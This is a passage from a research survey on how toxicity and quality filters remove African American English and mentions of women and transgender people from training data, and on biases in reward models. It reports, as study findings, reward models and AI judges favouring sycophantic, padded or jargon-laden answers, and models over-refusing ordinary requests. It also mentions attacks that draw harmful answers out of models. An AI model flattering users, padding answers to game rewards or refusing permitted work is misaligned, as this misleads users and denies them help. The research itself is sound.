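| OLMo-mix | 3.1 billion | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.2 billion | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

In C4, the blocklist cut the number of AAE documents by 37 percent, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole corpus shrank by about 8 percent. That is close to what Dodge and colleagues had found. AAE's share of the corpus fell by only 0.04 percentage points.

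But the blocklist explains only a little of AAE's scarcity. Without it, AAE would still make up only about one document in 900. Deas and colleagues suspect the choice of sources matters more than the filters, since everyday AAE is mostly spoken and transcripts of conversation are rare online.

A filter unrelated to toxicity seems to have had a much larger effect. FineWeb-Edu consists of the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational, and its share of AAE is about 30 times lower than FineWeb's. If both figures are roughly right, the classifier kept AAE pages at about one-thirtieth of the overall rate. Many of the lost pages may well have had little educational content, but a developer who worries only about toxicity filters would miss the loss of AAE.

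The AAE that survives also has different grammar. Deas and colleagues used a second classifier to look for 17 constructions in both versions of C4. The blocklist made all of them rarer, some more than others. The zero copula, as in "he running", was the most common before filtering but far less common afterwards, and the order of the most frequent constructions changed. A list of words can't detect a missing verb, so sentences with a zero copula must tend to occur on pages that contain listed words. Since constructions vary by region and class, the list may remove more text by some AAE speakers than by others.

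Much of the remaining text is a poor record of how people speak. About 12 percent of C4's AAE documents share a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics (nearly 15 percent without the blocklist). Native speakers read a sample of texts from C4 and judged that 51 percent of those in which they found features of AAE were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of that 51 percent didn't look human-written to them. Some came from corporate social media accounts, one of which told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below."

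### How far can the dialect counts be trusted?

Every count so far depends on a dialect classifier that was trained on tweets and does badly on web pages. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked its results for Deas and colleagues. They read 1,054 texts between them and mostly agreed on whether a text contained AAE. They found it in 44.7 percent of the texts that the classifier had scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0 percent of those it had scored above 0.9.

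So the classifier was least reliable when it was most confident. Many of the texts it mislabeled were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne, which contain words common in AAE tweets but no AAE sentences. Researchers often use a cutoff of 0.8 to be cautious, but on web pages this seems to give them a worse sample.

The speakers checked only texts that scored at least 0.5, and only about 60,000 C4 documents scored that high. The count of 280,604 includes every document for which AAE was the most likely of four options, even if its score was well below 0.5. Most of the counted documents therefore fall in a range that nobody checked, and nobody knows how much AAE the classifier missed. The true share of AAE in C4 could be well below 0.07 percent or above it.

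The finding that the blocklist removes AAE disproportionately is better supported. The native speakers found that documents the blocklist had removed were more likely to contain real AAE than those it had kept. The classifier's mistakes could explain the disparity only if text wrongly labeled as AAE were especially common among the removed documents. If the native speakers' finding holds generally, the blocklist removed more than 37 percent of the real AAE.

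The grammar counts also contain errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes that features unique to AAE, such as habitual "be", make automatic classification of features less accurate. So Deas and colleagues reported only broad trends and drew no conclusions about individual texts.

A dialect density, which estimates how strongly a dialect's features appear in a text, would be an improvement on the yes-or-no label. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* uses one for tweets. A density would suit a news article that quotes two lines of a song, though it still needs a reliable way to find the features. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) uses what website owners write about themselves instead of guessing from dialect. This measures text by a group more directly, but it only covers people who describe themselves on their own website.

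### Sixteen filters on the same dialect

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters of the kinds developers use today, including a language detector, a toxicity classifier and many quality filters. They used equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 pages that the dialect classifier had marked as AAE and as White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE pages lower scores on average, making them more likely to be dropped.

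This is probably right about the general direction, but the experiment is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose pages with a dialect score of at least 0.8, but in that range their own native speakers had found AAE in fewer than a third of C4 texts. Many of the "AAE" pages may therefore have been keyword lists, which a quality filter ought to reject. The AAE pages were also shorter, averaging 510 against 785 in length, and some filters are sensitive to length. A lower average score also doesn't show how many more pages a filter would remove, because that depends on the filter's threshold.

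Two of the three exceptions seem odd because they were filters that favor pages resembling Wikipedia. According to the survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), quality filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText tend to favor text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. One possible explanation is that Wikipedia has many articles about musicians, so these filters may have favored pages full of rappers' names.

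A second experiment compared transcripts of conversations in AAE, hip-hop lyrics and AAE tweets. The conversations and lyrics came from known sources, so they didn't need the dialect classifier. Eleven of the 16 filters favored the conversations over the other two sources, and 12 favored the tweets over the lyrics. The filters therefore treat different kinds of AAE differently, and the kind they favor most, everyday speech, is the least common on the web.

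### Mentions of women and men

The broadest comparison of filters on text about people is *What Are They Filtering Out?* by Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026). They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to learn how developers filter harmful text. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of such filtering. Some other reports described it in a sentence or two. Earlier developers sometimes published their filters and even the unfiltered data, but most of the recent ones did not. Outsiders can therefore test only filters that have been published or described well enough to rebuild.

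Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven of these filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They used software to find people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonized countries and ethnic minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

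| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (the one used for C4) | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
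| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The first five filters target harmful text, and they mostly remove women's mentions at higher rates. Stranisci and Hardmeier write that this is always so, which is slightly too strong. Hatebase removed a larger share of mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. Perspective removed so little that the difference between 0.11 and 0.13 percent comes to four or five mentions per sample. (Nobody will be able to repeat that part of the test for long: Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.)

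The quality filters removed far more text, and a larger share of men's mentions than of women's. Women made up 21.5 percent of all mentions in these samples before filtering. The Shutterstock list lowered this to 21.2 percent, while the OpenWebText filter raised it to 24.7 percent. A developer who applied both would probably end up with a larger share of women's mentions than in the original data. The toxicity filters could still do harm, because the mentions of women they remove may come from quite different contexts than those that remain.

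Much of the gender gap seems to come from sexual content, which the Shutterstock list targets and in which women appear more often. Among the Western women removed by the toxicity filters, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which isn't in the top five for Western women in the full data. Among the post-colonial women removed, "model" moved into the top five. The men removed had much the same occupations as the men in the full data.

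Some of the matches are mistakes. One of the five most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list was "dick", which is also a man's name. One of the five for Hatebase was "married to", and a filter that removes sentences containing that phrase will remove a lot of biographical text.

Quality filters cannot replace toxicity filters either. The Wikipedia version kept 85 percent of all sentences but 90.5 percent of those another filter flagged as harmful.

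The study covers only people the researchers could match to Wikipedia and Wikidata, where men and Westerners are overrepresented. It doesn't measure how filtering affects mentions of private individuals or of groups as a whole.

### Mentions of transgender people

In a second audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues added words for gender identities and nationalities. They ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl and reported how often each one flagged mentions of transgender and cisgender (not transgender) people.

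| Filter | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Stranisci and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that all the filters flag marginalized groups too often. Of the four filters, only the Shutterstock list flagged transgender mentions more often. Hatebase flagged them less often, which the researchers attribute to its lack of slurs against transgender people. The Shutterstock list also flagged 61.4 percent of mentions of women, compared with 47.3 percent of mentions of men, while the other three filters showed little or no difference between the two.

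According to the study's description of its method, the researchers calculated the percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the percentages also don't measure the chance that a filter would remove an ordinary sentence. This can badly distort a comparison between groups. Suppose a word list flags 100 of 1,000 cisgender mentions and 80 of 1,000 transgender mentions, while a classifier flags another 100 cisgender and 20 transgender mentions. The word list then accounts for 50 percent of the flagged cisgender mentions and 80 percent of the flagged transgender ones, though it flagged transgender mentions less often overall.

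The published numbers also don't fit that description. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four rates for each group would add up to at least 100 percent. They add up to 101 percent for transgender mentions but only 77 percent for cisgender mentions. Perhaps the researchers used a different threshold when they assembled the sentences. Either way, the gap between 48.5 and 76.8 percent is weak evidence about how much text on transgender people a real filter would remove, though it fits the earlier finding that the same word list removes many mentions of sexual orientation.

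For the audit, two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters had flagged, including sentences with political opinions and practical information. The Dolma classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts.

That figure shouldn't be taken as an error rate for filters in general, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so clear-cut abuse is probably underrepresented. The result also depends heavily on just two raters, who agreed 85 percent of the time. A larger and more varied group might have removed either more or less.

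### Was the removed text worth keeping?

A developer could reasonably reply that much of the lost text was abusive, pornographic or insulting to the groups in question, and that the filter is meant to remove such text. Most of the removed documents about gay people and lesbians that Dodge and colleagues read were offensive or sexual. Deas and colleagues asked their native speakers whether AAE texts were appropriate for a language model to produce and whether they reinforced stereotypes, and the speakers rated texts from the version of C4 without the blocklist worse on both questions. Undoing the blocklist entirely would bring back some text that many AAE speakers would rather a model never learned from.

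The judgments about stereotypes are unreliable, because the native speakers agreed with each other on that question no more often than chance would predict. They agreed only slightly more often on appropriateness. The blocklist also missed many texts it was meant to remove. The speakers rated 28.9 percent of the AAE texts it kept as inappropriate and 24.5 percent as reinforcing stereotypes. Many of these texts got past the list because their writers had replaced letters with asterisks or spelled a word differently.

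The reply also doesn't account for comparisons that hold meaning constant. If a harmless sentence gets a toxicity score of 6 percent in standard English and 95 percent in AAE, removing the AAE version does nothing to reduce abuse. The dispute is over how much of the total loss is harmless text like this, and no study has measured it for a whole corpus. Measuring it would require people who know the dialect to read a random sample of the removed text.

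Even then, adding AAE from some sources wouldn't improve the training data. Song lyrics and advertisements could teach a model a caricature of the dialect, and collecting private conversations without consent could harm the people who had them. Deas and colleagues also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in standard English. Those users may still write to the chatbot in AAE, and a model may need examples of a dialect to understand it, even if nobody wants the model to imitate it.

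## How do models trained on less toxic text behave?

Models trained on less toxic text produce less toxic text. They are also worse at predicting toxic text, African American English (AAE) and text about some minority groups, and slightly worse at recognizing toxicity. The effect on refusals is much less clear, because few of the experiments measured it.

### Early experiments on detoxified models

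Researchers usually test how well a model handles some kind of text by measuring its loss on that text. The loss is the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 50 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens, so a higher perplexity is worse.

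*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. Only one selected training data for GPT-2 itself, by fine-tuning it on comments that raters had marked as nontoxic. The other three act while the model generates text. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity, GeDi combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model, and output filtering draws ten continuations and returns the least toxic.

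The test text included nontoxic tweets in African American English (AAE) and equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. Detoxifying GPT-2 with PPLM multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on nontoxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at its strongest setting.

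That last figure comes from steering a finished model very hard, so it isn't evidence about filtering training data. Xu and colleagues did find that fine-tuning on nontoxic comments also hurt AAE disproportionately, but it was the only method that raters didn't find less fluent than the original GPT-2. Some of the damage to AAE probably came from fine-tuning on comments and testing on tweets.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered at Perspective toxicity thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents. They drew 25 continuations of each prompt and checked whether Perspective scored any above 0.5. For nontoxic prompts, this happened 44 percent of the time without filtering and 17 percent with the strictest filter. Redrawing toxic outputs from the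 unfiltered model, up to four tries in all, reduced the rate to 5 percent.

The table compares the loss of the most strictly filtered model with that of two unfiltered ones.

| Test documents from C4 | Unfiltered, 1.4 billion parameters | Strictest filter, 1.4 billion | Unfiltered, 417 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.37 | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| Toxicity score below 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.47 | 2.55 |
| Score from 0.1 to 0.5 | 2.43 | 2.80 | 2.68 |
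| Score of 0.5 or more | 2.62 | 3.52 | 2.91 |

Overall, the filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size, but it was better on clean text and much worse on toxic text. On the most toxic documents, filtering raised the loss by 0.90, which means that the model typically gave the correct next token only 41 percent as much probability as it would have without filtering. On the cleanest documents, the figure was 84 percent.

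Filtering also raised the loss more for tweets in AAE than for White-aligned tweets, widening a gap that already existed in the unfiltered model (5.53 against 4.77). It raised the loss more for Wikipedia sentences about female actors than for those about male actors, though the unfiltered model had predicted the two almost equally well (3.414 and 3.412). Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about any other group.

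Output filtering raised loss by a similarly small amount for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13, but this doesn't show that it treats the groups equally. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it can raise the loss per token of an n-token text by at most ln(1/ε)/n. A filter that blocked each text about women 99 percent of the time would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text about a woman by less than 0.05. A large gap in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, but a heavily biased filter can also produce a small one.

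As real toxicity becomes rarer, false alarms make up a growing share of what the Perspective classifier flags. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". Perspective also rated the model's continuations of AAE tweets toxic more often than its continuations of White-aligned tweets. Human raters found no clear difference, judging 2 percent of the AAE continuations and 4 percent of the others toxic, down from 11 and 10 percent without filtering.

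### Toxic output and the ability to recognize it

The most detailed comparison of thresholds came two years later, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the data. They trained some of the models on C4 (without its blocklist) after using Perspective to remove every document that scored above a toxicity threshold. They trained another on C4 with the least toxic documents removed instead.

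The next table gives changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4. Toxic output is averaged over three sets of prompts. Recognition is averaged over four tests of spotting hateful or offensive text, taken after each model was fine-tuned on labeled examples. Question answering covers many subjects unrelated to toxicity.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity | Question answering |
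|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove least toxic documents | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4's blocklist | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not reported |

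The strictest filter halved toxic output. It also made models worse at recognizing toxic text, mostly on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers. Accuracy on DynaHate's hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6 percent, while accuracy on Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 percent. The blocklist discarded nearly as much data as the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 but reduced toxic output by much less.

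Any one of the smaller changes in recognition could be noise, because the researchers had the resources for only one training run per filter. Their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by almost 2 percentage points on one test of recognition. But recognition fell steadily as the filter became stricter, both with C4 and with the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single result.

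Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter, which favors pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. It improved question answering but unexpectedly increased toxic output.

| Quality filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove highest-quality documents | 73.3% | +9.7% | −0.9% |
| Mildest filter | 90.6% | +7.3% | −0.1% |
| Second mildest | 83.9% | +10.4% | +1.1% |
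| Second strictest | 73.3% | +11.1% | +1.2% |
| Strictest filter | 45.6% | +9.6% | +1.8% |

One likely reason is that books contain a lot of profanity and sex. In the Pile, they scored high for both quality and toxicity, and removing them from the training data reduced toxic output by 6.2 percent, while removing Wikipedia increased it by 4.2 percent. But this can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents from C4 also increased toxic output.

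The increase in toxic output may also be smaller than it looks. Much of it comes from one set of prompts, about gender, race and religion, on which the unfiltered model produced toxic text 3.4 percent of the time. The researchers' other results for unfiltered C4 put that rate at 3.9 percent. With those results as the baseline, the strictest quality filter increases toxic output by about 4 percent instead of 9.6. The safest conclusion is that a quality filter doesn't reduce toxic output the way a toxicity filter does, and may slightly increase it.

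### Adding toxic text on purpose

These early studies mostly tested models right after pretraining. Developers now almost always train a model further before releasing it, so its toxicity after that further training matters more. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that including some toxic text in pretraining can make the final model less toxic.

Researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the data. They then tried four ways of making each model less toxic: a prompt asking for respectful text; supervised fine-tuning; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model; and steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated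 with toxicity. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts.

| Correction | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
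| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, but it was less toxic after every kind of correction. This benefit generally peaked when 4chan made up 10 to 15 percent of the data and shrank at higher proportions.

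Strong steering produced the most striking results, but they are less convincing than the DPO results because strong steering also damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one. It raised loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23 for the 4chan model and from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model. DPO allows a fairer comparison because it left the two models with nearly equal losses (2.73 and 2.71). After DPO, the 4chan model was much less toxic than the clean model.

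Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimized to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 percent of 200 requests with the clean model and 38.5 percent with the 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80 percent of requests with both models.

The paper describes its result as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. That claim is too strong, because the models were small and trained on at most 26 billion tokens, and the toxic text came from one unusually abusive forum. The experiments also didn't measure how often the models refused requests. But the result is evidence against judging a toxicity filter by the pretrained model alone.

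### Poor representation or missing text?

Filtering's effects on a model have two main explanations. One is that a model needs examples of toxicity to form a clear internal representation of it, and without them it can't recognize toxicity well or suppress it cleanly. The other is that toxic documents also contain much useful material, such as slang, arguments and frank talk about sex, so filtering leaves the model with less text of these kinds, or less text overall.

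Li and colleagues favor the representation account and illustrate it with a toy network. The network had to represent 12 features in a four-dimensional internal state, so the features' directions couldn't all be orthogonal. They defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's. Features with little training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding data brought their entanglement close to the average. If toxicity is entangled with a harmless feature in a real model, suppressing toxicity will also damage that feature.

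In the real models, simple classifiers were trained to detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head, one of the small components that a language model uses to relate words to each other. Their average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in a model trained with 25 percent 4chan data than in one trained without it. The gain was larger in some heads, which matters because steering uses only the most accurate ones. This fits the account, though the difference is modest for such a drastic change in the data.

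The simplest version of the rival account, that filtered models do worse because they have less text, doesn't fit the results for recognizing toxic text. Longpre and colleagues found that removing the least toxic 8 percent of C4 improved both recognition and question answering, while removing the most toxic 5 percent made both slightly worse. The losses that Welbl and colleagues measured don't fit either, since a general shortage of text wouldn't be expected to hurt performance on toxic documents five times as much as on clean ones.

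A model's general ability can depend more on how much text it is trained on than on how toxic that text is. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on a small corpus in which 3.39 percent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them slightly reduced the model's performance and greatly reduced its social bias. Removing the same number of nontoxic sentences reduced performance just as much, so the loss came from having less text. It didn't reduce bias to the same extent, which shows that the larger drop in bias came from removing toxic text in particular.

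None of these experiments rules out the more plausible version of the rival account, that the filtered model lacks particular kinds of text that happen to be toxic. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so their clean model saw as much C4 as the others. But the models trained with 4chan data saw more text in total, and much more forum conversation. A better control would add the same amount of polite forum conversation instead. If that made models just as easy to correct, the toxicity itself would not explain the effect.

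### Does filtering make models refuse more?

Filtering could plausibly make a model refuse more or less often. A model that has seen little harmful text might fail to recognize a harmful request and comply. Or it might learn a crude rule in later training and refuse anything that looks suspicious (over-refusal). The pretrained models in the older experiments only continued text, so their toxicity scores can't show which effect occurs.

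In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that models trained on less toxic text comply too readily with harmful requests. They used classifiers to score web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model only on text that scored 0. They then trained this model and one trained on unfiltered text to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned both on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals. The filtered model then complied with 43.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 38.8 percent for the unfiltered model.

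Maini and colleagues attribute the difference to the filtered model's lack of exposure to unsafe text. That may be right, but the filter also removed a lot of factual material, and the five-point gap between the models isn't large. To remedy the problem, they put harmful text back in a safer form. Adding rewritten versions that explain the context lowered compliance to 33.6 percent, and adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses lowered it to 25.1 percent.

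They also measured over-refusal, using 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, but only for the full method. Their results section reports no increase, while their introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness. These tests can't show what filtering alone would do, because the full method also trains the model on thousands of written refusals.

The clearest measurement of over-refusal after a pretraining filter comes from filtering a subject, medicine, rather than a tone such as toxicity. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed medical documents from the training data, then fine-tuned the model to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. This didn't happen when they filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents.

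Toxicity may not work the same way. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting unfamiliar words, whereas toxic sentences consist mostly of words the model has seen in harmless contexts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that filtering gives lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge, but not against toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. The proposed reason is that rudeness and compliance require no precise knowledge, so a model can learn them from almost any text.

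Even knowledge can be hard to remove without harming a model's other abilities. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which a model should explain what a drug does but refuse to name a drug that would cause harm. They removed every statement of the form "heart failure can be caused by drug B" but kept "drug B leads to heart failure". The model could still work backwards from the effect to the drug. When an attacker supplied the first words of its answer, it gave the harmful information 30.6 percent of the time. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought this close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46 to 53.89 percent. Although the model was tiny and the world artificial, it is unusually clear that accuracy fell because the deleted text contained facts the model needed for harmless answers.

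None of these studies measured how filtering toxic text from pretraining data, on its own, affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. Refusal rates in released models don't show this, because later training also has a large effect on them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as it learned to refuse toxic requests, and found that its probability of refusing a completely normal request reached about 10 percent during the early and middle parts of that training. To isolate the filter's effect, researchers would have to give models trained on filtered and unfiltered data identical safety training, then ask both the same harmless questions.

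## What else changes when answers are selected for helpfulness?

The answers that people pick as more helpful tend to be longer, more heavily formatted and more direct than the ones they reject. Models trained on these choices exaggerate at least the length and the formatting. Some groups of raters penalize refusals, while others reward them. This evidence comes from preference data and from reward models and language models trained on it, not from filtered web text.

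### A reward for length alone

Researchers knew by 2020 that RLHF makes answers longer, but they mostly dismissed this as a quirk of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues found that length explained much of RLHF's gains at the time. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains people's ratings of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by votes on Stack Exchange. RLCD contains conversations for which a language model wrote both answers, one of them after being told to be unhelpful.

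To separate length from everything else, they sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after RLHF within each band. A gain within a band owes almost nothing to length. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length,

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. They set L somewhat above the original model's average length. The win rates below are the share of comparisons with the original model's answers that a panel of simulated raters decided in favor of the new ones.

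| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, standard RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight original answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| Mean tokens, original model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens, standard RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
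| Mean tokens, longest of eight original answers | 141 | 249 | 117 |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models. A preference for long answers among the simulated raters doesn't seem to fully explain this. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers than the length-only training did, but they won less often.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model discourages padding by repetition, so the model has to reach the target length by adding description. When they removed the penalty, the answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew even longer and the win rates fell to 53 and 51 percent.

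The labels only mildly favored longer answers, which were preferred in 56 percent of WebGPT pairs, 60 percent of Stack pairs and 63 percent of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Some of the stronger link is legitimate, because random disagreement among raters weakens the link between length and labels, and a reward model averages that disagreement out. But the reward models also seem to have learned little from most pairs. The pairs they scored most confidently were mostly those where the longer answer was preferred, and their most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

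These were weak reward models by current standards. The one for WebGPT agreed with only 61.5 percent of held-out labels, so the formula didn't have much to beat. The experiment is still a good reason to distrust a win rate as proof that RLHF has taught a model what its developers wanted. (Subtracting a penalty for length from the reward often made training fail.)

### Lists, jargon and flattery

Long answers also tend to contain more lists, more technical terms and more caveats, so a correlation with length doesn't show which feature a reward model responds to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They studied length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

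A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any quirks of machine rewriting would appear in both. They made 100 pairs for each feature, collected three human judgments of each pair and took the majority. Then they scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on a widely used collection called Skywork.

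On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. Disagreement was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance, but only about 15 percent for structure, because people liked lists too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 when people chose and +0.36 when a reward model did. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's. The change of sign matters more than the ratio, because noise in human judgments can shrink a correlation toward zero but can't explain why people mildly disliked the features while the model fairly strongly preferred them.

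The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, an answer with a list beat one without a list 65.5 percent of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without jargon 54.4 percent of the time. People favored jargon less in the controlled pairs than these labels suggest. One likely reason is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with real expertise, while the rewritten answers added jargon without adding expertise. A reward model trained on ordinary answers can't easily distinguish jargon from expertise.

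Many developers now use general-purpose language models to label preference data, but these had a different weakness, a preference for sycophantic answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked them about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. All three models are old now, so the figures may not hold for their successors.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and rewrote the rejected answer to add it. Each new pair trains the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer to the jargon-filled or vague one. The researchers then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and pick the better answer.

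The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The gap between how often people and reward models favored a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Nearly all the drop in disagreement came from vagueness, where it fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy.

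With 100 pairs per feature, changes of three to five points could be noise. But the method tends to overcorrect, because the added pairs penalize a feature whether or not people like it. That works for vagueness, which the researchers had good reason to treat as a flaw, but less well for lists.

### How little biased data it takes

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how many biased labels it takes to make a reward model score answers higher for using lists or bold text. They started with UltraFeedback, a collection of answers graded by GPT-4, and removed every pair containing the format being tested. Then they added a few pairs of answers that differed only in that format, always labeling the formatted version as better. They tested the reward models on 200 more pairs of the same kind.

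| Biased pairs, as a share of the data | List version scores higher | Bold version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

The full collection had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14 percent is at most about 100 pairs. Adding that many raised the rate at which the reward model scored lists higher from about half to more than 70 percent of cases.

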